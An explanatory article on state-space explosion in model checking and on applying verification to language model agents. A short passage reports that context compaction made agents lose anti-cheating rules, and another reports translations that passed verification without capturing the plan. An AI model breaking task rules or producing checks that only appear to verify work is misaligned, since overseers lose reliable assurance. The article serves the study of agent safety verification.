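# State-space explosion in model checking, the techniques that reduced it, and their counterparts for language model agents

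## What model checking does and why the number of states explodes

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system can break a stated rule. The system may be a circuit, a communication protocol or a program with several parts running at once. An engineer describes it as a finite model and writes the rule in a formal language. A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach. If the rule can fail, the checker prints a run of the model that breaks it.

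Model checking dates from 1981. Before then, verifying a program meant constructing a proof by hand from axioms and inference rules. This worked for small programs but scaled badly to large ones, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982), a paper for a 1981 workshop, replaced the proof with a search through the states of the system. Joseph Sifakis and his student J. P. Queille independently developed essentially the same method in Grenoble. The protocol researcher Gregor Bochmann had already published a method for exploring the states of communication protocols in 1978. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes his view that model checking added nothing to state exploration itself, but offered a more elegant way to state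 rules about what must eventually happen. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award. The citation, quoted in ACM's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview* with Emerson, credits them with developing a "highly effective verification technology".

The number of states to search grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system, and this obstacle has driven much of the research since.

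### Two processes and a lock

*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives a small example in which two processes share a resource, such as a bank account, and a lock should keep them from using it at the same time. Each process cycles through three regions of code: noncritical, where it does other work; waiting, where it tries to get the lock; and critical, where it uses the account. A waiting process may enter its critical region only when the lock is free, and it takes the lock in the same step. It frees the lock when it leaves. Only one process moves at a time, and the model does not specify which.

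A state is everything about a system at one moment that can affect what it does next. Here, it consists of the region of process 1, the region of process 2, and whether the lock is free. With three possible regions for each process and two lock values, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If both processes start in their noncritical regions with the lock free, the system can reach only eight of them.

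| State | Process 1 | Process 2 | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | noncritical | noncritical | free | 1, 2 |
| 1 | waiting | noncritical | free | 3, 4 |
| 2 | noncritical | waiting | free | 3, 5 |
| 3 | waiting | waiting | free | 6, 7 |
| 4 | critical | noncritical | taken | 0, 6 |
| 5 | noncritical | critical | taken | 0, 7 |
| 6 | critical | waiting | taken | 2 |
| 7 | waiting | critical | taken | 1 |

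The eight states and the 14 arrows between them form the state graph. Where a state has two successors, either process may move next. A model checker has to cover every path through the graph, not just the one the scheduler picks during a test.

The standard mathematical form of such a graph is the Kripke structure, M = (S, I, R, L):

- S is a finite set of states.
- I is the set of initial states, here only state 0.
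- R is the transition relation: the set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can move from state s to state s′ in one step. The pair (1, 4) belongs to R and the pair (4, 1) does not.
- L attaches to each state the basic facts that are true there. If C₁ stands for "process 1 is in its critical region", L puts C₁ on states 4 and 6, and likewise C₂ on states 5 and 7.

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, also require every state to have at least one successor, so that every run can go on forever. A system that halts gets an arrow from its last state back to itself. Their graph for the lock problem records only moves between regions and ignores what a process does inside one. A checker's verdict applies to the real system only if modelling decisions like this one leave out nothing that matters to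 the rule. Sifakis notes in the Turing lecture that exact models are fairly easy to generate for hardware. Software is harder, because someone must first define precisely what each construct of the programming language does.

### Rules about runs

The rules specify what must never happen or what must eventually happen. Temporal logic expresses them with operators that apply to a run, which is a path through the graph from an initial state. Many rules need only two of these operators. G p ("always p") is true of a run if p holds in every state, and F p ("sometime p") is true if p holds in at least one state. The system satisfies a rule if all of its runs do.

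The purpose of the lock is then G ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), which means that the two processes are never critical at the same time on any run. This is a safety property, a rule that the system never reaches some bad state. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. If W₁ stands for "process 1 is waiting", the formula G (W₁ → F C₁) means that whenever process 1 is waiting, it eventually becomes critical.

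The lock satisfies the first rule, because no row of the table has both processes critical. It breaks the second, because states 1, 3 and 7 form a loop. In state 1, process 1 is waiting. Process 2 then starts waiting too, takes the lock and frees it, which returns the system to state 1 with process 1 still waiting. The model allows this to repeat forever. As Baier and Katoen point out, the model leaves open which process goes first when both are waiting, and this has to be settled later in the design. A first-in, first-out queue would break the loop.

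The example also shows that a finite run is enough to prove a safety violation, because the violation happens at a definite moment, whereas a liveness property fails only on an infinite run. In a finite graph, finding such a run means finding a path into a loop where the good thing never happens.

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a cash machine must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. To check this rule, we can add one bit to the state that records whether a correct PIN has been entered. A state in which the machine pays out while the bit is zero is then an ordinary bad state. The extra bit can double the number of states.

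### Searching for a bad state

Checking a safety property of this kind is a graph search. The checker keeps a set of visited states and a stack that holds the path from an initial state to the current one.

1. Put an initial state on the stack and mark it as visited.
2. Look at the state on top. If it is bad, stop and print the stack from bottom to top.
3. If it has a successor that is not yet in the visited set, put that successor on top, mark it as visited and return to step 2.
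4. If it has none, remove it and carry on with the state below.
5. When the stack is empty, start again from any unvisited initial state. If none is left, the rule holds.

Because of the visited set, each state goes onto the stack only once. The search therefore takes time proportional to the number of reachable states plus the number of transitions between them, and memory proportional to the number of reachable states. The checker does not need the graph in advance because it can compute each state's successors from the program text during the search.

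Checking more complicated rules takes little more time. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla use a branching-time logic, CTL, in which every temporal operator has a prefix, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". For example, EF bad holds in every state from which some run leads to a bad state. Their algorithm breaks a formula f into its subformulas and works from the simplest to the most complex, marking each state with the subformulas that are true there. For EF bad, it starts at the states already marked "bad" and follows transitions backwards, marking every state it reaches with EF bad. Each subformula takes one pass over the graph, so the total time is O(|f| (|S| + |R|)), the length of the formula times the total number of states and transitions. The original 1981 algorithm took time quadratic in the size of the graph.

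For formulas without the A and E prefixes, like the two lock rules above, the standard algorithms take time exponential in the length of the formula but still linear in the size of the graph. People write short formulas, so this is usually bearable. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) observe in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* that the difficulty in practice comes from the size of the model.

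What the search prints when it hits a bad state is a counterexample: a run of the system that ends in a violation of the property. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, a lecture course, gives a good one for a faulty version of Peterson's algorithm, which protects a shared resource without a lock. In the correct version each process first raises a flag to announce its interest, then gives way by setting a shared variable x to the other process's number. It may enter when x equals its own number or when the other's flag is down. Now suppose a programmer swaps the two assignments, so that each process gives way first and raises its flag second. The change looks harmless. Yet the following run is possible:

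- Process 2 sets x to 1.
- Process 1 sets x to 2.
- Process 1 raises its flag.
- Process 1 finds the other flag down and enters.
- Process 2 raises its flag.
- Process 2 finds x equal to 2 and enters as well.

The counterexample points to the swapped lines. If the checker had reported only "unsafe", the programmer would have had to find this ordering of steps alone, and ordinary testing might never produce it. Anyone can confirm the error by replaying the six steps, without trusting the checker. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples and reported that some people use model checking only to get them. His first checker, EMC, could not produce them for rules about all runs. Michael Browne added this ability to a later checker, MCB, in 1984.

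### Where the states come from

An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph is fast only while the graph is small. A system of n processes with m states each can have up to mⁿ states, because each state of the whole system combines one state from every process. Data has the same effect. A counter of n bits goes through 2ⁿ states as it counts, even without concurrency. Engineers describe a system by listing its parts, so adding another such process adds one part to the description but multiplies the number of possible states by m. State explosion is this exponential growth of the number of states with the number of components or variables.

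mⁿ is an upper bound, and some combinations may be unreachable, as ten of the 18 were for the lock. In Peterson's algorithm, only ten of 72 are reachable. But the number of reachable states can still grow exponentially, as it does when n processes share the lock. There are 2·3ⁿ combinations in all. If no process holds the lock, each is noncritical or waiting, which gives 2ⁿ reachable states. If one process holds it, that process is critical and each of the others is noncritical or waiting, which gives another n·2ⁿ⁻¹. The total is (n + 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states.

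| Processes | Combinations on paper | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 118,098 | 6,144 |
| 17 | about 258 million | 1,245,184 |
| 30 | about 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 17 billion |

In his 2009 Turing lecture, Emerson estimated that plain enumeration could handle about 10⁶ states. Seventeen copies of a three-region process exceed that limit. The earlier EMC model checker handled far fewer states, between 10⁴ and 10⁵ at about 100 per second, according to Clarke. Bigger machines have raised the limit since 2009, but each additional process slightly more than doubles the number of states, so doubling the memory is not quite enough to add one.

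The problem is worse for programs with ordinary variables. Baier and Katoen give the example of a program with ten locations, three Boolean variables and five integers between 0 and 9. The program would fit on a page, but it has 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ = 8,000,000 possible states, eight times Emerson's figure. Adding one 50-bit array multiplies that number by 2⁵⁰, to about 9 × 10²¹. A checker that handled a billion states a second would need about 285,000 years to check them all.

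Message buffers also multiply the number of states. In the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme, a sender repeats each message until the receiver confirms it. In Baier and Katoen's version, the timer has two locations, the sender eight and the receiver six. Two channels hold ten messages each, with four possible values for a message on the first and two for a message on the second. The total is 2 × 8 × 6 × 4¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 3 × 2³⁵ states, or about 10¹¹. The timer, sender and receiver contribute a factor of only 96, while the contents of the buffers contribute a factor of about a billion. If a buffer has unlimited length, or a variable can hold any integer, the number of states can be infinite, and then there is usually no algorithm that can determine in every case whether the system has the property being checked.

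### The worst case

For many systems, there are algorithms that avoid visiting the states one by one. There is almost certainly no algorithm that does this for all systems, because deciding whether a system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of components. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

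Composed systems are this hard to check because they can simulate computers. With one component for each memory cell and another for the control unit, n + 1 small components can carry out any computation that fits into n cells. Deciding whether the system reaches its bad state then means deciding whether the computation ever halts with the answer "yes". In the Turing lecture, Clarke therefore calls the explosion unavoidable in the worst case, assuming that P and PSPACE differ, which few complexity theorists doubt.

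Demri and colleagues studied whether the difficulty lies only in the number of components, k, and is mild when k is small. Plain search on a description of total size n takes time of the order of nᵏ. A better algorithm might take f(k)·nᶜ, where the exponent c does not depend on k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, nᵏ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵏ·n, an example of the second form, is about a million. They examined reachability, several temporal logics and several notions of equivalence between systems, and found that every one of these problems very probably has no such algorithm.

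Better data structures do not solve the problem in general either. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no data structure can represent the set of initial states that satisfy a formula and stay polynomial in size for all models and formulas. The result applies to every data structure in which a state can be looked up in polynomial time.

But these theorems cover all systems, including ones that nobody would build. Engineers make circuits out of repeated blocks and protocols out of identical stations, and a program's threads mostly run independently. The lock with 30 processes has 17 billion reachable states, but the processes are interchangeable, so checking mutual exclusion requires knowing only how many are waiting and whether one is critical, which leaves 61 cases. Clarke's lecture lists four breakthroughs against the explosion: symbolic representation, partial-order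 reduction, bounded checking and abstraction refined by counterexamples. Each relies on some regularity of this sort and gains little or nothing on systems that lack it, so none of them removes the worst case. Success on circuits is therefore weak evidence that a technique will work on a different kind of system. To judge whether it will, one has to know which regularity it depends on and check whether the new system has it.

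## Language model agents described as transition systems

An agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads text, writes a message or an action such as a tool call, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task or hits a limit. The scaffold is the ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, executes its actions and enforces the limits. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and observations in one run.

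*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight to London for under $500. The agent can search for flights, look at the user's calendar and book a flight. An obvious safety property is that the agent never books before the user has confirmed. To check this property with the methods of the previous section, one first needs to know the agent's states and transitions.

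### The state and the step

The context is the text the model reads before each step: the task, the earlier messages and actions, and the results of those actions. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the context determines how likely each possible next message is. The result of an action also depends on things outside the context. For example, a booking can fail because the airline sold the last seat after the agent checked availability. The state is therefore a pair (c, e), where c is the context and e is the condition of everything outside it that can affect the run, such as files, databases, websites and the scaffold's own counters.

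One step from (c, e) goes as follows:

1. The model samples an output a, with probabilities that depend only on c.
2. The scaffold executes a. The environment changes from e to e′ and returns an observation o.
3. The scaffold appends a and o to the context. The new state is (c·a·o, e′).

Researchers define the boundary between agent and environment differently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models, takes the context window as the state and counts the scaffold as part of the environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts the scaffold as part of the agent and only the tools as the environment. The choice matters little for verification as long as the state includes everything that affects the next step.

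The harder problem is e. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent working in a company's files and services. The hidden state may include millions of documents, the configuration of every service and the system logs, and the agent sees only what its tools return. A circuit checker starts from a complete description of the circuit, but nobody has such a description of a company's network.

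### Where runs branch

In the lock example, runs branched because either process could move next. An agent's runs branch for other reasons.

The first is token sampling. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, appending the chosen token is deterministic, so all the randomness in writing comes from the draw. Developers can sometimes remove it by setting the temperature parameter to zero. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues did this for GPT-4o in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), but found that GPT-5 no longer supported the parameter.

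The user is another source. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark in which a user inspects the work and asks for changes, trials averaged about seven user messages. One of the longest trials had 27 user messages and over 1,000 agent steps.

Most of an agent's outside input comes from tools, such as a failed test, a changed page or a server that does not answer. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In an average session, user messages started 8.9 steps and tool results started 73.6.

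A language model supplies exact probabilities for its tokens, but nobody has exact probabilities for what users and websites will do. Koohestani and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of transition system. If every outcome has a known probability, the system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process, in which some choices have no probabilities, and a checker can compute the worst case over all ways of making those choices.

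The standard formula for turning a model's scores into token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Taken literally, the transition relation then contains every possible token sequence, including a command to book without confirmation. Unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens or the scaffold blocks the command, the agent can break any rule that its tools allow it to break. Koohestani and colleagues likewise assume that the model may choose any action the scaffold permits. In model checking, asking only whether a violation can happen therefore mainly tests whether the scaffold prevents it, whatever the model writes. It is more useful to evaluate the model itself by how probable the violation is.

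### A tree of histories

The lock has a state in which both processes are waiting. Two runs lead to it, one in which process 1 starts waiting first and one in which process 2 does. The state does not record the order, so a checker explores what follows only once.

The booking agent may likewise search for flights and then read the calendar, or read the calendar first. Neither action changes anything outside the context, but the two runs' contexts contain the same results in a different order. The contexts are therefore different texts, and the model may respond to them differently. By the definition of a state, the two runs are in different states.

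*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the general condition. If each state identifies the history that produced it, the reachable states form a tree rooted at the initial state. This holds even when outcomes are random, as long as the state records each outcome. The paper's cases include agents whose context records tool outputs.

In a tree, no state is reached twice, so the visited set that made graph search practical never finds a match. The two-process lock has eight reachable states however long it runs. If each state also recorded the full sequence of earlier states, there would be 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 different states after 31 steps. Similarly, suppose an agent can consult ten read-only sources, each at most once, and each always returns the same text. There are 1,024 possible sets of sources it may have consulted so far, but 9,864,101 possible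 orders, and each order is a separate context.

Agents sometimes lose their history. When the context nears the model's limit, the scaffold has a model summarize the work, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction, and Zhu and colleagues found it in 9.7% of their sessions. Two branches could then reach the same state if they produced the same summary in the same environment, but this is improbable because the summary is itself sampled text.

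Compaction may also remove important information. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied it in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) using ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt contains three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. Simplifying the state in this way can therefore do harm, because an agent that has lost a rule may do things that it would not have done before.

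Whether the tree is finite depends on the scaffold. Koohestani and colleagues show that an agent with a fixed amount of persistent memory and a finite number of possible inputs and actions has a finite-state model. An agent that can write and reread files without limit can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can check every such agent, as with systems that have unlimited buffers. In practice, step limits, timeouts and token budgets keep runs finite.

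### How fast the tree grows

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the vocabulary of a language model as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median step produced 214 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a single step of that length has 100,000²¹⁴ = 10¹⁰⁷⁰ possible outputs.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, and many of the rest amount to the same action in different words, so it is fairer to count only distinct actions. If an agent chooses among b distinguishable actions at each of T steps, it has bᵀ possible action sequences. If each action can also have r distinguishable results, there are (b·r)ᵀ possible sequences of actions and results.

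Recent measurements indicate the size of T. *Interlock* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, reports a median of 40 tool calls over 32,370 completed runs. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of 114 computer-use tasks, the best run on each task used a median of 76 calls (range 14 to 471). The table counts each tool call as one step and ignores differences in results.

| Tool calls | Where this length occurs | Sequences, b = 2 | Sequences, b = 10 |
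|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | median user request, Zhu and colleagues | 4 | 100 |
| 25 | median session, Zhu and colleagues | about 34 million | 10²⁵ |
| 40 | median run, *Interlock* | about 10¹² | 10⁴⁰ |
| 76 | median best run, *WeaveBench* | about 8 × 10²² | 10⁷⁶ |
| 176 | 90th percentile of sessions, Zhu and colleagues | about 10⁵³ | 10¹⁷⁶ |

Plain enumeration reaches Emerson's limit of about a million states at step 19 if b is 2, and at step 6 if b is 10. A computer with a thousand times the memory would add ten steps in the first case and three in the second. Half of all requests to a coding agent are short enough for plain enumeration, but half of all sessions are too long even with two choices per step.

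The value of b is a modelling decision. Zhu and colleagues observed more than 80 different tools, with the three most popular in each product making up over 80% of calls. But one of those three runs shell commands, and the number of possible commands is unlimited. b is small only if the modeller sorts the commands into a few classes, such as "reads a file", "changes a file in the project" and "anything else". The sorting is sound only if it puts no dangerous command in a harmless class.

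### What researchers have verified so far

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies demonstrates model checking on realistic long tasks. They say software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench take 100 actions or more, and tasks for autonomous research assistants take 500 or more. Checkers for workflow graphs that a developer drew in advance can handle thousands of nodes, but most agents decide what to do as they go.

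Dantas and colleagues explain the limit by exponential growth: the model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at each step, so the states multiply with the length of the plan. This explanation holds for an agent but not for a plan that is already written. Ramani and colleagues had a language model translate written plans into input for the model checker NuSMV, with a variable called "stage" that steps through the actions in order. If the starting state is fixed and the actions have predictable effects, the NuSMV model has one path, whose length grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. The explosion comes from checking everything the agent might do in response to everything that might happen. Checking a single plan takes much less computation, but the result no longer applies once a tool returns something unexpected and the agent changes the plan.

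One reviewer selected the survey's studies. When three of its authors later screened the results of a repeated search, they agreed on 11 relevant works that the survey had missed. So "none of 38" is good evidence that checks on long tasks are rare, but not proof that there are none.

### What the classical techniques require

The techniques that made model checking practical for circuits and protocols depend on six conditions, though no single technique needs them all:

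- **States that recur.** Storing visited states saves work only if different runs reach the same state, and merging states helps only if some of them are interchangeable. With the full context in the state, an agent never returns to an earlier one.
- **A transition relation available as a formula.** Some techniques handle huge sets of states at once by calculating with a formula for the relation. One can derive such a formula from the scaffold's code. The model's weights define one too, but with billions of parameters, and for a remote website there is usually none to be had.
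- **Actions that commute.** Two actions commute if both orders lead to the same state, in which case a checker may need to try only one order. Reading two files commutes as far as the disk is concerned, but not as far as the context is.
- **An abstraction that keeps all behaviour.** An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and perhaps more. If it never reaches a bad state, neither does the system. A model built only from recorded runs offers no such assurance, because the agent may do something that nobody has recorded.
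- **A bound on depth.** A search of all runs up to k steps proves safety if no run is longer than k. Agents do well here, because the scaffold can enforce a limit, although a useful limit may be in the hundreds.
- **A precise property.** The checker has to be able to tell, for every state, whether it is bad.

### Writing the rule down

The last condition is the easiest to meet for a lock but often the hardest for an agent, as the three ProgramBench rules show. One forbids internet access, which a scaffold can detect from network traffic. Another forbids copying the original program's source or binary into the submission. Comparing files catches exact copies but not lightly edited ones. The third requires an original implementation that does not derive from the reference program, and no simple test on a state can decide whether a submission meets that requirement.

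Even a rule about a single tool call can be formalized incorrectly. Suppose the user of the booking agent says "ask me before you book". An engineer might write G (book → confirmed), where "confirmed" becomes true when the user agrees to a flight and stays true. This formula allows an agent that got approval for a $200 flight to book one for $450 instead, and a checker would report no violation even though the user never approved that booking.

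Language models could do the translation, but the evidence on how well they do it is limited. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into the planning language PDDL. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence "Very Low", the bottom of their four levels, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different. The numbers come from one benchmark in a narrow domain and concern planning problems, not safety rules. For temporal logic, they cite a different test in which accuracy was 44.4% without help and 86.11% when a person could clarify the request.

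GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones translate much better. On the simplified plan-checking task of Ramani and colleagues, GPT-4o's translations gave the correct verdict on 52% of the plans that the checker could process, compared with 96% for GPT-5. The 24.8% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for current models. But in several cases, GPT-5 wrote a model that passed verification without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do, so a correct verdict does not show that the translation was correct. GPT-5 was also right more often, 99.6% of the time, when it judged the plans directly without a model checker. Translating plans into formal logic is worthwhile only if it yields a guarantee, which requires a faithful translation.

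Dantas and colleagues consider this problem circular. Verifying that a formal rule means what its author intended requires a correct formal description to compare it with, and a new domain has none. Experts can write and review the rules by hand, but agents work in far more domains than there are experts in formal methods.

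## Enumerating states one at a time: remembering, hashing and symmetry

The most direct way to check a precise rule is explicit-state search, which visits the reachable states one at a time. In *Fighting State Space Explosion*, a review of more than 100 papers, Pelánek still considers this the best approach for many communication protocols and programs.

### The frontier and the visited table

The search described earlier kept the current path on a stack. Pelánek gives a more general version with two collections of states. The frontier holds the states found but not yet explored, and the visited table holds every state found so far.

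1. Put the initial state into both collections, unless it is already bad.
2. Take a state out of the frontier. If the frontier is empty, the rule holds.
3. Compute the state's successors from the program text.
4. If a successor is bad, stop and report the violation. If it is good and not yet in the table, add it to both collections.
5. Return to step 2.

If the frontier is a queue, the search is breadth-first, and the first violation it finds takes no more steps to reach than any other. The checker can print the run that led there if it records the state from which it first reached each state.

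*Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Miller, Donaldson and Calder, points out that building the graph during the search helps mainly when the system violates the rule being checked. The search then stops at the first violation and may have built only a small part of the graph. If there is no violation, it has to build the entire reachable graph.

Suppose a program goes through k stages, and at each stage it takes one of two branches that both lead to the same state at the start of the next stage. The graph is a chain of k diamonds, with 3k + 1 states but 2ᵏ paths from one end to the other. Without a table, the search explores the rest of the chain again every time it reaches a stage.

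| Stages | States | Paths | States explored without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,024 | 4,093 |
| 20 | 61 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,301 |
| 30 | 91 | about 1.1 billion | about 4.3 billion |

The last column also gives the number of states if the program writes down every branch it takes, as an agent does in its context.

The table uses a lot of memory. *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (Holzmann, 1996) estimated a typical state at about 1,000 bits, so a gigabyte held about ten million states. Disks were larger, but each lookup went to an unpredictable location and took about a hundredth of a second, so ten million lookups took more than a day.

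### Storing less than the whole state

A hash function turns a state into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same state. Hash compaction uses such numbers to store a short code in place of each state. In the version of Stern and Dill, in *Improved Probabilistic Verification by Hash Compaction*, one hash function chooses a slot in the table and an independent one computes a code of, for example, 40 bits. The checker then looks at the slot:

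- If the slot is empty, the state is new, and the checker stores its code there.
- If the slot holds a different code, the checker tries another slot.
- If the slot holds the same code, the checker treats the state as visited.

The last decision can be wrong, because two different states have the same 40-bit code with probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. When this happens, the checker skips a new state and perhaps everything reachable only through it. To bound the probability of any such omission, Stern and Dill divide the expected number of comparisons with other states' codes by 2⁴⁰. Filling all 80 million slots of a table takes about 1.34 billion comparisons, so the bound is about 0.12%. The codes take up 400 megabytes, whereas full states of 100 bytes each would take up eight gigabytes.

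Bitstate hashing, which Holzmann introduced in 1987 and built into his model checker SPIN, records visited states in an array of bits instead of storing a code for each state. All the bits start at 0. Two hash functions assign each state two positions in the array. If both bits are already 1, SPIN treats the state as visited. Otherwise it sets them to 1 and explores the state.

Dillinger and Manolios, in *Fast and Accurate Bitstate Verification for SPIN*, tried this on a protocol with 606,211 states and a table of one megabyte, or M = 8,388,608 bits. That is less than 14 bits per state. With k hash functions, a given bit is still 0 after i states with probability (1 − 1/M)ᵏⁱ. SPIN therefore skips the next new state with probability

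(1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵏⁱ)ᵏ.

For k = 2, about 13.5% of the bits are 1 by the end, so the probability of skipping the last state is 0.135², or 1.8%. The probability averages 0.63% over the whole search, or about 3,800 skipped states. Using eleven hash functions, the best number for this table, reduces the expected number of skipped states to about 96. Real searches miss somewhat more, because some states are reachable only through skipped ones. With two megabytes and 21 hash functions, the search missed no states in 93% of 20,000 runs.

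Holzmann compared bitstate hashing with an earlier form of hash compaction that used 64-bit codes. His test protocol had 427,567 states, which took 72 megabytes to store in full. The table shows the share of states that each method reached.

| Memory (megabytes) | Bitstate hashing | Hash compaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2.09 | 99.9% | 61.3% |
| 1.05 | 99.5% | 30.6% |
| 0.52 | 98.5% | 15.3% |
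| 0.26 | 85.7% | 7.7% |

Hash compaction is better as long as the table has room for every code, but its coverage drops sharply when the table is full. Users rarely know the number of states in advance. When they don't, Dillinger and Manolios's *Bloom Filters in Probabilistic Verification* recommends Holzmann's method with two hash functions.

Neither method is strictly sound. The checker keeps the full states along the current path, so any violation it reports is real. But it may miss a violation, with a probability that depends on the hash functions and not on how often the system would fail in use.

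These methods give no useful savings for an agent whose state includes its whole context. No state recurs, so the search doesn't need a table of visited states. VeriSoft, a checker for C programs, works in roughly this way. According to Miller and colleagues, it stores the states on the current path and as many others as fit in the remaining memory. Memory then no longer limits the search, but time still does.

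### One representative for many symmetric states

A checker can also merge states that are different but equivalent. In state 1 of the two-process lock, process 1 is waiting and process 2 is noncritical. In state 2, their roles are reversed. If we swap the process numbers throughout the graph, states 1 and 2 change places, as do states 4 and 5 and states 6 and 7, but the arrows remain correct.

Such a relabelling is called an automorphism. It is a permutation α of the states such that whenever the system can move from s to t, it can also move from α(s) to α(t). Two states belong to the same orbit if an automorphism maps one to the other. The lock has five orbits: {0}, {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}. Symmetry reduction explores one representative of each orbit, so it explores five states instead of the eight in an ordinary search.

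There are n! ways to renumber n interchangeable processes, so an orbit can contain up to n! states, or 3,628,800 for ten processes. An orbit reaches this size only if every process is in a different local state, because swapping two processes in the same local state changes nothing. But Emerson and Sistla noted in *Symmetry and Model Checking* that the saving can be exponential even without such large orbits. The lock with n processes has only 2n + 1 orbits. For 30 processes, that gives the 61 cases mentioned earlier instead of 17 billion states.

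The rule must also be symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the processes swap numbers. "The two processes are never critical at the same time" is symmetric, but "Process 2 is never critical" is not. If the representatives happen to be states 4 and 6, the checker never visits a state in which process 2 is critical, so it would wrongly report that the second rule holds.

To use symmetry, the checker has to know the automorphisms before the search starts, so they have to come from the program text, for example from the fact that all processes run the same code. Computing them from the full graph would be pointless, because a checker that can build the full graph can check it directly. Some modelling languages also have a special data type for values that the checker may permute freely.

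The checker must then find the representative of every state it generates. If all processes are interchangeable, it can simply sort their local states, so (waiting, critical, noncritical) and (noncritical, waiting, critical) both become (critical, noncritical, waiting). For arbitrary groups of symmetries, Clarke, Emerson and colleagues prove in *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking* that even deciding whether two states share an orbit is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. A ring of n stations is easier because the checker can try all n rotations, but the saving is then at most a factor of n.

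### Savings on realistic models

Pelánek tested several of these techniques on models that came with existing checkers and on other public case studies. Symmetry reduction worked on only a few models, where it usually reduced memory use to between 8% and 50% of the original. A simpler technique, dead variable reduction, resets variables whose current value the program will never read again, so that states differing only in those values merge. It worked on nearly all models and usually reduced memory use to between 10% and 90% of the original. Keeping only some of the visited states in memory reduced it to between 10% and 30% in most cases, at the risk of exploring some states twice. Compressing the stored states reduced it to about 60%.

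No single technique got far below 5%. Research papers often report larger reductions, which Pelánek attributes to simple models with unrealistically large parameters. A lock with 30 identical processes is one example. Most real systems have fewer identical parts and more distinct ones.

Pelánek recommends combining many simple techniques. If symmetry alone would cut memory use to 30%, partial storage to 20% and compression to 60%, all three together would cut it to 3.6%, provided the savings multiply. In a system where each new component doubles the number of states, this 28-fold reduction makes room for four more components.

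### Checking a language model without memory

Some language model systems use a frontier and track visited states. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes programs that search through partial solutions written by a model. But these programs look for one good solution and may discard branches that a model labels invalid, so they cannot show that no bad state is reachable.

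The closest counterpart to explicit-state model checking is a tool by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process and supplies a prompt template with gaps for the values of the current state. The tool then builds a graph:

1. It fills in the template for the initial state and asks the model for an action.
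2. It extracts the action from the reply. If there is no valid one, it can fall back on a default action.
3. It adds every state that the environment may move to after this action, with its probability.
4. It does the same for each new state until there are none left.

The graph includes only the actions the model chooses. Because the model's choice is fixed in every state, the graph is a Markov chain, and the probabilistic model checker Storm computes the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

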